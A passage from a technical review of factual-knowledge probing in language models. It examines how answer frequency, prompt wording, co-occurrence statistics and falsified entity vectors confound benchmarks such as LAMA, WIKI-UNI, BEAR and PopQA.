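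LAMA-UHN's filtering does not address guesses based on how often each answer occurs. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) compared the T-REx questions before and after filtering in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* The average number of questions per relation fell from 830 to 661, and the average entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread, fell slightly from 3.6 to 3.4. The answers are therefore a little more concentrated than before, and a model that always gives the most common answer for a relation still does well.

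### Balancing the answers

The balanced test set that Cao and colleagues built, called WIKI-UNI, deals with frequencies instead. BERT-large's score fell to 16.5 percent on it.

What BERT predicted hardly changed. The table shows the share of questions, averaged over relations, that the most frequent answers and predictions account for.

| | Most frequent one | Five most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, LAMA | 22.0 | 48.0 |
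| Correct answers, WIKI-UNI | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| BERT-large's predictions, LAMA | 31.1 | 57.9 |
| BERT-large's predictions, WIKI-UNI | 27.1 | 52.2 |

In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions correlate above 0.8. For birthplaces, BERT-large predicts nearly the same few cities on both tests, and these happen to be common answers in LAMA. Cao and colleagues conclude that LAMA scores mostly measure how well a prompt fits the test set's answers.

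That seems too strong. Always giving the same answer would score about 1.7 percent on WIKI-UNI, and BERT-large scores almost ten times that. Jiang and colleagues found something similar on LAMA by calculating accuracy for each answer and then averaging, so that rare answers count as much as common ones. By this measure, the best fixed answer drops from 22.0 to 2.2 percent, while BERT-base drops only from 31.1 to 22.8. BERT clearly uses information about the subject, but this information may just be the name, because WIKI-UNI has no name filter and the Fiat Multipla question could appear in it unchanged.

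The prompt-only distribution, which Cao and colleagues obtained by hiding the subject, is a more direct control because a model can't look up an entity that the question doesn't identify. If a knowledge-augmented model answers "Florence" to both "____ was born in ____" and "Dante was born in ____", the graph isn't needed to explain the second answer. The model may still have found Florence in the graph, so the control doesn't rule that out. Cao and colleagues ran it on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, neither of which has a resource attached.

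### Better prompts, or a better fit to the test?

The prompt's wording greatly affects LAMA scores. BERT predicts "Intel" as the developer of DirectX with the original template, but "Microsoft" when "created" replaces "developed". Jiang and colleagues therefore searched for better prompts automatically. They collected phrases that link known subjects and objects in Wikipedia sentences, and made paraphrases by translating prompts into German and back. They then scored each candidate on a separate set of Wikidata triples. Using the best single prompt per relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1 to 34.1, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 39.6.

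They presented these scores as a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows. Cao and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. They measured how far each prompt's prompt-only distribution lies from the distribution of LAMA's correct answers, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions *p* and *q* over possible answers *o*, it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{o}p(o)\,\log\frac{p(o)}{q(o)}$$

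The divergence is zero when *p* and *q* are identical and grows as *q* gives less probability to the answers that are common in *p*. The hand-written prompts scored 30.4 with a divergence of 12.3, and the mined ones scored 39.5 with a divergence of 10.4. AutoPrompt, which searches for the words that most increase the probability of the correct answers, scored 40.4 with a divergence of 10.3.

Three averages that fall in line are not much to go on, but the individual prompts are more telling.

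| Relation | Prompt | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0 | 24.7 |
| Citizenship | x returned to y | 43.6 | 6.3 |
| Work location | x used to work in y | 11.0 | 19.1 |
| Work location | x was born in y | 40.3 | 2.2 |
| Instance of | x is a y | 30.2 | 23.0 |
| Instance of | x is a small y | 52.6 | 14.0 |

"Was born in" scores nearly four times as high as "used to work in" when the question is where someone worked, even though it is a worse way to ask. With the subject hidden, it still leads BERT towards the cities that are common answers in the test. Part of the improvement could still be genuine, since many people work where they were born, and "x is y citizen" is ungrammatical and probably produces an adjective such as "French" instead of a country.

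Common answers also seem to account for much of the gain that Jiang and colleagues report. The single prompts that raised BERT-base from 31.1 to 34.1 leave its score unchanged at 22.8 when every distinct answer counts equally. The best combination adds 3.8 points by that measure, compared with 8.5 by the usual one. Kalo and Fichtel (2022) report in *KAMEL* that Zhong and colleagues trained a network with random initial weights on the triples that researchers use to optimise prompts, and it reached 21 percent on LAMA. The network had no knowledge from earlier text training to retrieve, so its score came from patterns in those triples.

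Prompt search can also change how much an attached resource appears to help, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence about where a model's answers come from. With hand-written prompts, Jiang and colleagues found that ERNIE led BERT by one point (32.1 to 31.1). With a combination of prompts fitted to each model separately, the lead grew to 4.2 points, which they took as a sign that good prompts bring out real differences between models. But they also tried each model's prompt weights on the other. On the same facts, ERNIE led by 0.9 points (40.5 to 39.6) with the weights fitted to BERT and by 4.3 points (43.8 to 39.5) with the weights fitted to ERNIE. KnowBert scored 26.2 with the hand-written prompts, five points below BERT, although Poerner and colleagues had found it ahead.

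### Subtracting the prompt's bias

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured how much accuracy comes from the prompt alone. They hid the subject, noted BERT-base's top answer, and gave that answer to every question in the relation. With hand-written prompts, this scored 5.2 percent on LAMA. With OptiPrompt, a method from Zhong and colleagues that replaces the prompt's words with optimised vectors, it scored 16.5 percent on LAMA and 17.6 on LAMA-UHN, but only 1.7 on WIKI-UNI. So removing helpful names does not prevent this kind of guessing.

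They then tried to remove the bias from the model's predictions. Just before BERT chooses a word for the blank, it has computed a vector *v* for that position. Xu and colleagues computed this vector once with the subject and once without, and let BERT choose from the difference:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}}=\mathbf{v}_{\text{with subject}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{subject hidden}}$$

When asked about the religion of Albanians, BERT-base first answered "Christian", which the prompt favours with a probability of about 90 percent. After the subtraction, it answered "Muslim", the answer in LAMA. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy before and after the subtraction. The scores are higher than those Petroni and colleagues reported because the model could choose only among answers of the right type, such as cities.

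| Prompts | LAMA | LAMA-UHN | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 37.1 → 32.4 | 27.2 → 22.5 | 20.0 → 24.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues' | 38.1 → 31.0 | 29.0 → 21.2 | 19.7 → 24.3 |
| AutoPrompt | 43.9 → 33.4 | 33.4 → 22.1 | 20.6 → 24.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 49.7 → 34.1 | 39.8 → 23.1 | 23.1 → 25.7 |

The correction cuts OptiPrompt's lead over the hand-written prompts on LAMA from 12.6 points to 1.7, so most of that lead seems to have come from fitting the answers. On WIKI-UNI the correction raises every score. This shows that a biased prompt, besides adding undeserved points, also pulls the model away from answers it could otherwise give. BERT's low score on WIKI-UNI therefore understates what it has learned.

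The same correction on Llama 2 7B, a much larger model from 2023, lowered its LAMA score from 51.9 to 48.4 and raised its WIKI-UNI score from 27.5 to 31.9. The two scores still differ by 16.5 points. Either the correction leaves much of the bias in place or, perhaps more plausibly, WIKI-UNI is a harder test because its answers are rarer.

### Newer tests and newer models

Kalo and Fichtel's KAMEL has the same difficulty. It covers 234 Wikidata relations, allows answers of any length, and drops questions in which the subject's name contains the answer. On the 40 relations it shares with LAMA, the 13-billion-parameter model OPT-13b scored 52.9 on LAMA and 24.0 on KAMEL, with ten examples in the prompt. The drop isn't due only to the removal of guessable answers, because many of KAMEL's questions concern little-known subjects such as small municipalities. Some of the remaining answers can also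 still be guessed. OPT-13b scored 93 percent on animal breeds because most of the animals are racehorses and the answer is nearly always Thoroughbred.

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, combined several of these remedies. Their main test has 7,731 questions on 60 relations, with equally frequent answers within each relation and a preference for well-known subjects. They also point out that just seven of WIKI-UNI's 41 relations supply over half of its questions, and keep their own relations to roughly equal size. Instead of filling a blank, the model compares complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". For a model that predicts the next word, the score of a statement with tokens *w* is

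$$\log P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

and the statement with the highest score counts as the model's answer. A similar calculation works for BERT-type models.

Unlike LAMA, BEAR allows answers of more than one token, so it helps explain RoBERTa's poor LAMA scores, which complicated the comparisons for CoLAKE and K-Adapter. In the average LAMA relation, RoBERTa-base's vocabulary splits the answer into several tokens for 63 percent of questions. On BEAR, RoBERTa-base trails BERT-base by only two points, 16.4 to 18.4, and RoBERTa-large beats BERT-large by 21.5 to 19.9. Much of RoBERTa's apparent lack of knowledge was probably an artefact of LAMA. If so, CoLAKE and K-Adapter's scores below plain BERT are weaker evidence against their graphs than they seem.

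However, BEAR's name filter compares only spelling. It removes the question of who makes the Apple Watch but would keep a question about Jean Marais's native language.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) ran BEAR with five wordings per relation in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*. BERT-base scored 18.1 percent, ModernBERT-large (a recent model of the same type) 22.0, Qwen3.5-9B 51.0 and Llama 3.1 8B 62.2, while random choice scores 4.7. Guessing common answers and matching names therefore can't explain most of what current models get right. But all the models in both BEAR studies are ordinary language models, so the scores show how much they can answer with no attached resource. If a graph is attached to Llama 3.1, the answers the model could already give without it are a larger confound on BEAR than they were for BERT on LAMA, even though BEAR is the cleaner test.

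Using many prompts also reduces the influence of a lucky one. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, expanded LAMA-UHN from 41 templates to 4,100 and varied the subjects' names, which gives about 260 phrasings of each question. Their BELIEF benchmarks report the average and the spread across phrasings. Averaging helps because different prompts favour different answers. For the relation "instance of", with the subject hidden, the model gave the word "science" a probability of 53 percent on one template but an average of 8 percent over all templates.

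| Model | Average template | Best template per relation | Right with any phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 13.6 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 34.3 | 71.0 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four examples | 72.7 | 77.3 | 86.3 |

Zhao and colleagues treat the last column as an approximate upper limit on what a model has stored. This limit is probably too high, because with hundreds of attempts at a question, some prompt is likely to produce the right answer by chance. The first column, without examples, can understate what a model has stored. Adding four examples with the same wording more than doubles Llama 3's average, partly by showing it what kind of answer to give. A team that gave examples to a graph-equipped model but not to the plain model could easily attribute the gain from the examples to the graph.

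Newer models are still sensitive to prompt wording. In *PROOF*, Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues (2026) turned a July 2026 snapshot of Wikidata into 18,486 multiple-choice questions and put each to 18 open models in nine wordings. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 57.6 percent with the standard wording. Asking for a concise answer lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 26.5 points and raised Granite 3.3 8B's by 14.8. Some of the variation in scores reflects willingness to answer more than knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scored 6.6 percent, below chance, because it mostly chose "I don't know".

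Two of the nine wordings suggested a wrong answer. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to an expert, Llama 3 8B abandoned 72 percent of the answers it had previously got right, but it switched to the suggested answer less than one percent of the time. As with altered graphs, a fall in accuracy doesn't mean that the model adopted the answer in the prompt.

### Co-occurrence survives the filters

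A model can still answer the remaining questions from text statistics, because none of these test sets removes co-occurrence. "Kampala" doesn't resemble "Uganda", and in a balanced test it is the answer no more often than any other capital, but a model may have seen the two words together thousands of times. BEAR makes this more likely by favouring well-known subjects. As Kissling and colleagues note, its facts are meant to be in the training text, because the test measures what models learn from it.

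To control for this, researchers have to examine the training text as well as the questions. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) adds counts of how often BEAR's facts occur in the text a model trained on. *Under the Influence* (2026) changes the text itself. For BEAR facts that a model has learned, the researchers delete every sentence in which the subject and object appear together, including under other names. They also delete sentences that mention only one of the two, unless that entity has at least 30,000 mentions. Deleting every sentence about France, for example, would remove so much text that the model might change for other reasons.

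## How far counts in the training text predict the answers

When a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often a subject and an answer appear together in it and check how well these counts predict the model's answers. If a model takes its answers from an attached resource, the counts should predict them less well.

### From counts to guesses

Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text and the training data of the GPT-Neo and GPT-J models. For each LAMA subject *s*, they counted the documents that also contain a possible answer *o*. They then guessed the answers from counts alone, in three ways. The marginal baseline ignores the subject and picks the candidate that is most common in the whole collection. The joint baseline picks the candidate that shares the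 most documents with the subject, which amounts to ranking candidates by their conditional probability given the subject:

$$P(o\mid s)=\frac{n(s,o)}{\sum_{o'}n(s,o')}$$

where *n* is the number of shared documents. The third baseline uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which corrects for the fact that some words are common everywhere:

$$\text{PMI}(s,o)=\log\frac{P(o\mid s)}{P(o)}$$

The following table uses the capital of Canada as an example. The counts in the second column are invented figures from an illustration by Kang and Choi, and the totals in the third column are also invented.

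| Candidate | Documents with "Canada" | All documents | $P(o\mid s)$ | $P(o)$ | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 8 | 6,900 | 0.03 | 0.69 | −3.16 |
| Toronto | 246 | 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Ottawa | 19 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.94 |

The marginal baseline predicts London, the joint baseline Toronto, and PMI Ottawa. PMI happens to be right, but none of the three uses the word "capital", so each would make the same prediction for Canada's largest city.

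On LAMA's T-REx questions, the joint baseline got about 60 percent right when it could choose only among the correct answers to questions about the same relation. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, did about as well under the same restriction. The restriction helps the baseline a great deal, because the list of candidates already limits it to capitals when the question asks for one. Toronto would be on the list only if the test also asked for the capital of Ontario.

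Equal scores don't show that GPT-J works like the baseline, so Kang and Choi also examined its errors. In 38 percent of them, GPT-J chose a word that shares more documents with the subject than the correct answer does. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs (5,167 shared documents) instead of Nokia (1,744). The share of such errors was 15 percent when the correct answer had a fairly high conditional probability and 95 percent when that probability was close to zero. Much of this rise is unavoidable, because almost any wrong answer has a higher count than an answer that hardly ever appears with the subject. But GPT-J's wrong answers also had an average conditional probability of at least 0.26, however low the correct answer's was, which is stronger evidence that the model favored words that often appear with the subject. Still, in the other 62 percent of errors, the correct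 answer shared at least as many documents with the subject as GPT-J's answer did, so GPT-J can't have been choosing by joint count alone.

### Answers from word vectors alone

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, built a baseline from static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. They trained the vectors on Wikipedia with fastText, a program that learns them from the company words keep. To answer a question, they took the subject's vector and chose the candidate whose vector points in the most similar direction:

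$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o\in C}\;\cos(\mathbf{v}_s,\mathbf{v}_o)$$

*C* is again the set of correct answers for the relation, and it is the method's only information about what is being asked. The table gives P@1 in percent. BERT's score on LAMA is higher than in earlier comparisons because here BERT also chose from these small sets.

| Method | Vocabulary | LAMA | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | – | 22.0 | 23.7 |
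| BERT-base | 30,000 | 39.6 | 30.7 |
| fastText | 30,000 | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| fastText | 120,000 | 34.3 | 25.0 |
| fastText | 1,000,000 | 41.2 | 33.4 |

With a large enough vocabulary, fastText beats BERT, and its lead grows on LAMA-UHN, the version that leaves out questions whose names help give away the answer. When Dufter and colleagues left out every question whose answer is the most frequent one for its relation, BERT's score fell to 35.7 and fastText's rose to 42.5, so common answers don't explain the lead.

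They suggest that BERT may also answer by finding the candidate of the right type that is most closely associated with the subject. The scores are consistent with that but don't establish it. BERT can infer the type of answer, which static vectors do badly, and it handles names that its vocabulary splits into several pieces better than they do. The baseline does establish that a model can score about 40 percent on this version of LAMA without being able to read the relation.

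This applies directly to models that attach entity vectors. E-BERT's vectors come from Wikipedia2Vec, a method related to fastText. A nearest-neighbour search over those vectors, without BERT, would show how many of E-BERT's answers they already contain as word associations.

### Estimating causes without retraining

A correlation between counts and answers could have another cause, since words may often appear together because the text often states the fact. The most direct test would be to change the counts and retrain the model, which is expensive. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) instead estimates the effect from existing models and their training text.

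They began by drawing a graph of what they assumed influences what, with nodes for the subject, the relation, the wording, the counts, the training text and the prediction. Such a graph determines which variables an analyst must hold constant to isolate one effect. If *X* is the suspected cause, *Y* the outcome and *Z* the variables to hold constant, the effect of setting *X* by intervention is

$$P(Y\mid do(X))=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid X,Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

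In the main analysis, *X* is whether an answer appears in the same sentence as the subject more often than any other answer does, *Y* is whether the model gives that answer, and *Z* is the number of times the subject and answer appear together, grouped into five bands. For each subject, Elazar and colleagues matched the most frequent answer with the second most frequent. Safari, for example, appears with Apple 269 times and with Google 256 times.

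Apple does make Safari, so a model that had learned this fact would also prefer that answer. They therefore added sentences that call for the same type of answer but have a different meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of ____". A model that fills in "France" there is ignoring the sentence's meaning. The table shows the estimated effects in percentage points, including those of two other possible influences: whether the exact sentence occurs in the training text and whether an answer is the most frequent one with that wording.

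| Model | Exact sentence | Most frequent with the wording | Most frequent with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 other BERT-base models, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

A rule that always picks whatever appears most often with the subject would score 100 in the last column. A model that always gives the true answer scores 0.2, and networks with random weights all score within half a point of zero. So BERT's score of 18.5 comes from something it learned in training, and not just from answering correctly.

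These estimates are reliable only if nothing outside the graph affects both the counts and the predictions, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that no one can test this. The results for single relations suggest one factor that probably does affect both, which is whether the subject's name contains the answer. The effect of subject co-occurrence is 57.7 points for "manufacturer" and 57.6 for "capital of", but only 1.9 for "place of birth". Many product names contain the maker's name. Every sentence about the Fiat Multipla contains "Fiat", so the count is high, but BERT could also copy the answer from the question. Because the graph has no node for this, the method would attribute the copying to co-occurrence. Names are less likely to explain the large effect for capitals.

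Li and colleagues don't depend on this assumption, because they changed the input directly by hiding words. They measured which words BERT-type models rely on and whether this reliance helps. When a model correctly restored a fact in a Wikipedia sentence, they asked it about the same fact in several other wordings and scored its accuracy and consistency. Models did better the more they had relied on the words that determine the fact. Reliance on words that often appear with the answer made little difference, and reliance on words near the answer was associated with worse results.

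However, 44 percent of the words that determine a fact were also among the words that appeared most often with the answer. Hiding "Dante" in a sentence about his birth removes both the subject of the fact and a word that often appears near "Florence". Corpus counts are ambiguous in the same way, because "Dante" and "Florence" may often appear together through a loose association or because many sentences state that he was born there.

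### Rare facts with and without retrieval

None of the models in these studies had a resource attached. Researchers extend the method to models that have one by comparing accuracy on common and rare facts with and without the resource.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first established how strongly accuracy depends on counts when a model has no attached resource. They used software to identify the entities in several training collections, then counted the documents that mention both a question's main entity and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They read a sample of 300 of these documents and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. BLOOM, a public model with 176 billion parameters, answered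 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the entity and the answer, and over 55 percent when ten thousand did.

They then ran the kind of experiment that Elazar and colleagues had considered impractical, though with a smaller model. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time after removing the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Those documents made up about 30 percent of the text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but only slightly on those with few. This is strong evidence that the documents cause the correct answers. But deleting them removes plain statements of the fact along with loose associations, so the experiment can't show which of the two the model used.

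Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder to answer. Human annotators who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest facts. GPT-Neo models given a Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer also became less accurate as the number of relevant training documents rose. When the models were given the top three paragraphs found by BM25, a standard search method that matches words, their accuracy improved at every document count. It improved most on rare facts, where it was no longer low.

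Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found a similar pattern with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions they made from Wikidata triples. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a six-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model answered 15 percent correctly without retrieval, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19 percent correctly. Retrieval helped most with these subjects. For well-known ones, GPT-3 did as well or better without it.

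They also compared GPT-3's answers to each question with and without a retrieved paragraph, and checked whether the paragraph contained the correct answer.

| GPT-3's answers | Share of questions | Paragraph contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the paragraph | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the paragraph | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

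With retrieval, GPT-3 answered 41 percent of the questions correctly. It got 17 percent right only with the retrieved paragraph, so those answers may well have come from the resource. It also got the other 24 percent, more than half of its correct answers, right without the paragraph, but the paragraph usually contained the answer too. For about 4 percent of all questions, GPT-3 was right both times although the paragraph lacked the answer, so those answers probably came from its weights.

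### Why a flat curve is weak evidence

These results fit the prediction that an attached resource makes accuracy depend less on the training text. But accuracy can be equal on rare and common facts without the resource supplying the answers to both. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions about common facts and 20 percent of questions about rare facts correctly from its weights. If it uses retrieved passages only where it would otherwise fail, and they raise its accuracy on rare facts to 60 percent, it becomes equally accurate on both, even though every correct answer about a common fact still comes from its weights.

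Guessing can also make a model as accurate on obscure subjects as on famous ones, even with no attached resource. For PopQA's questions about which country something is in, Mallen and colleagues found high accuracy and no link between accuracy and popularity in any of the models they examined closely. They attribute this to clues in the questions, such as names. A knowledge-augmented model that did equally well on famous and obscure places could be guessing in the same way.

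A model that copied every answer from its passages would still do better on common facts, so a remaining slope doesn't show that a model ignores its resource either. Facts that are common in one body of text tend to be common in others. Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between their counts for trivia questions in Wikipedia and those in four other collections. BM25 also found the right Wikipedia paragraph somewhat more often for common facts, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that retrieval systems may favour well-documented subjects. The test in which Kandpal and colleagues used paragraphs chosen to contain the answer avoids this problem, so its reversed slope is better evidence than the BM25 result.

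A similar problem affects methods that train facts into the weights. Kang and Choi trained their models further on 70 percent of the LAMA facts. Overall accuracy rose substantially, but even on the facts they had just been trained on, the models did worse when the subject and answer rarely appeared together in the Pile.

A resource can also help a model that has already trained on its contents. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) cites a finding by Fang and colleagues that letting a model search its own training data improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training computation. *QuCo-RAG* uses corpus counts to decide when to retrieve. Mallen and colleagues had earlier used page views in a similar way, retrieving only for less popular subjects, and raised GPT-3's best score by 5.3 points to 46.5 percent. Any answer these systems give without searching must come from the model rather than the resource.

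### Better counts from open training text

Mentions of an entity are hard to count accurately. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city and the animal. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) marked every mention they could identify in English Wikipedia, including pronouns, and trained 12 models of up to one billion parameters on the text. At least 97 percent of the passages they retrieved for an entity were about it, compared with as few as 27 percent for a search by name and aliases.

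The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted accuracy on PopQA better than page views or the counts for either entity alone. The largest model answered 66 percent of questions correctly when subject and answer often appeared together, compared with 7.4 percent overall. But during training, the model forgot some facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than 1,000 passages, and learned some with ten or fewer such passages. It did better on common facts when the training text named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description.

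Other recent work finds a similar relationship. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), how often a fact appeared in the training text of OLMo, a fully open model, strongly predicted whether the model recalled it, from early in training. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that model size and how often a topic appears in training data together explain about 60 percent of the variation in how well 16 models recall scholarly references, leaving about 40 percent unexplained.

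Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, tested OLMo 2 on facts from its training text and on events that happened after its release. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, correctly answered about 80 percent of multiple-choice questions on facts from web text it had trained on, and about 44 percent of those on later events. The researchers had already removed any question about later events that one of their models could answer without the options. OLMo 2 can't have recalled the answers it got right about later events, so a model with a resource attached could also get many such questions right without using it.

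They also found that OLMo 2's internal state often contained information about rare facts that was missing from its answers. A retrieved passage may therefore sometimes help a model express what it has already learned. In that case, a large gain on rare facts would overstate how much of the knowledge came from the passage.

Gottesman and colleagues used their counts to study what happens when the input contradicts the training text. They gave their largest model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is" and recorded how often it continued with the false answer. It did so most often when the subject and true answer had rarely appeared together in training. It repeated a false answer less often when that answer had frequently appeared with the subject, the opposite of what a simple preference for frequent pairings would produce.

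## Training with wrong, random or noise knowledge

A more direct test than counting words is to falsify the attached resource, retrain the model and see how much worse it does.

### False facts in text and in entity vectors

Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter*, ran this experiment on BERT, which learns only from text, and on ERNIE and K-Adapter, which also learn from Wikidata. They falsified facts in two ways. Same-type substitution replaces an entity with another of the same kind, so "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" becomes "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple". Different-type substitution uses an entity of another kind, as in "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple", which is impossible because a company can't be a CEO.

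The researchers altered different training data for each model. For BERT, they replaced names in Wikipedia text and trained the model from scratch on the result. For ERNIE, they kept the text and replaced only the entity vectors that accompany it, so a sentence about Tim Cook still named him but came with another entity's vector. For K-Adapter, they replaced entities in the facts used to train the adapter and kept the underlying RoBERTa frozen, as in the original design. The table gives the share of training examples they altered and the LAMA scores in percent.

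| Model | What they altered | Training examples | Share altered | LAMA, true facts | LAMA, same-type | LAMA, different-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Names in the text | 14.5 million | 93% | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
| ERNIE | Entity vectors | 6.1 million | 91% | 29.21 | 25.31 | 25.67 |
| K-Adapter | Entities in the facts | 5.6 million | 84% | – | – | – |

The shares of altered examples are nearly the same for BERT and ERNIE, but the losses are very different. With same-type substitution, the fraction of the score that each model loses is

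$$\text{BERT: } \frac{28.18-11.62}{28.18}\approx 59\% \qquad\quad \text{ERNIE: } \frac{29.21-25.31}{29.21}\approx 13\%$$

ERNIE kept about 87 percent of its score when most of its entity vectors were wrong, most likely because it was still trained on correct text. It starts from the weights of an ordinary BERT, and Cao and colleagues did not alter the Wikipedia sentences used in its further training.

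Cao and colleagues read the same table as showing that knowledge injection works. The table partly supports this, because a fall of 3.9 points suggests that the content of the vectors makes some difference. But it doesn't show that most of ERNIE's correct answers come from the vectors. BERT has no attached resource, so its much larger fall only shows that a model trained on false text learns false facts.

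Even the 3.9-point difference may overstate what the true vectors contribute. ERNIE scores 1.0 point above this BERT with true vectors and 2.9 points below it with false ones. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but it suggests that the false vectors hurt performance beyond the loss of useful information. A version of ERNIE trained the same way without any vectors would separate these effects, but the experiment did not include one.

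Different-type substitution should also lower scores more than same-type substitution, since a company's vector is a worse replacement for a person's vector than another person's is. BERT does lose a further 1.3 points, but ERNIE scores 0.4 points higher. The table reports a single score for each model, so a difference that small could easily be chance.

To show that the alterations affected the model, Cao and colleagues give an example where they changed Cicero to Lorde and Rome to Disney, and BERT then completed "Lorde was born in" with "Disney". This is stronger evidence than a lower score, but they don't report how often it happens, and the example comes from BERT rather than ERNIE.

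The experiment also altered only entities that were people, places or organisations. LAMA also covers other things, such as cars, so the Fiat Multipla would have kept its own vector. ERNIE's loss might have been larger if every vector had been wrong. The team reported no LAMA results for K-Adapter, although it had trained altered versions of it. Those versions would probably also have kept most of their score, because K-Adapter's base model is frozen.

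A deeper problem is that the network can adapt during retraining. Because false vectors don't help predict hidden words, an ERNIE trained on them can learn to rely more on the text. The normal ERNIE might then take a correct answer from a vector while the retrained one takes the same answer from its weights. The 13 percent loss therefore measures how much ERNIE's performance depends on training with true vectors, which may be less than how much the normal ERNIE uses them.

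### Tasks that supply the answer in the text

Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of a particular task. They did this five times per task with different random seeds and compared the averages with a t-test. The tasks included finding names in sentences, naming the type of an entity, answering questions and checking claims. Some of the average scores follow.

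| Model | Task | True facts | Same-type | Different-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Natural Questions (question answering) | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
| BERT | FEVER (checking claims) | 88.58 | 88.40 | 88.23 |
| ERNIE | Open Entity (types of entities) | 73.85 | 74.13 | 74.26 |
| ERNIE | FewRel (relations between entities) | 88.41 | 86.88 | 85.15 |
| K-Adapter | TACRED (relations between entities) | 70.81 | 70.47 | 70.44 |
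| K-Adapter | CosmosQA (reading comprehension) | 80.04 | 79.52 | 79.99 |

Cao and colleagues made 17 such comparisons for each kind of substitution. Only ERNIE's drop on FewRel was statistically significant, and this was true for both kinds. They conclude that the correctness of the injected facts is not the main reason these methods improve performance.

BERT's results are the most striking, because the altered version had lost more than half of its LAMA score but did as well as before on Natural Questions. This may be because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers skipped the document search for Natural Questions and FEVER and gave the model the right document each time. A model that can read the answer in a document does not need to have stored it. Cao and colleagues take the result to mean that stored facts matter little even when a task requires specific knowledge, but in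 this set-up the model didn't have to supply that knowledge.

A difference can be real even if it is not significant over five runs. On FIGER, another test of entity types, ERNIE's average fell from 71.43 to 70.00 with different-type substitution. The difference was not significant because individual runs varied by more than a point. K-Adapter's original gain on entity typing was about that size, so a test like this could miss the loss of that gain.

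### FewRel, where the vectors contain the answer

FewRel gives the model a sentence with two marked entities and asks how they are related. Its labels are Wikidata relations, and ERNIE's vectors come from Wikidata triples. Because of the way TransE arranges these vectors, subtraction gives an estimate of the relation:

$$\mathbf{r}\approx\mathbf{o}-\mathbf{s}$$

The model may therefore be able to predict the label from the two entity vectors alone. To measure this, Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier that ignores the sentence. It finds the known entity pairs whose vectors are most similar to the new pair's and gives the new pair the same label.

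| Method | True vectors | Same-type | Different-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, vectors only | 69.67 | 42.10 | 17.71 |
| ERNIE, sentence and vectors | 88.41 | 86.88 | 85.15 |

With true vectors and no text, the classifier scores almost 70. It still scores 42 with vectors from other entities of the same type, probably because a wrong person's vector still indicates a person, and knowing that the pair consists of a person and a place rules out many relations.

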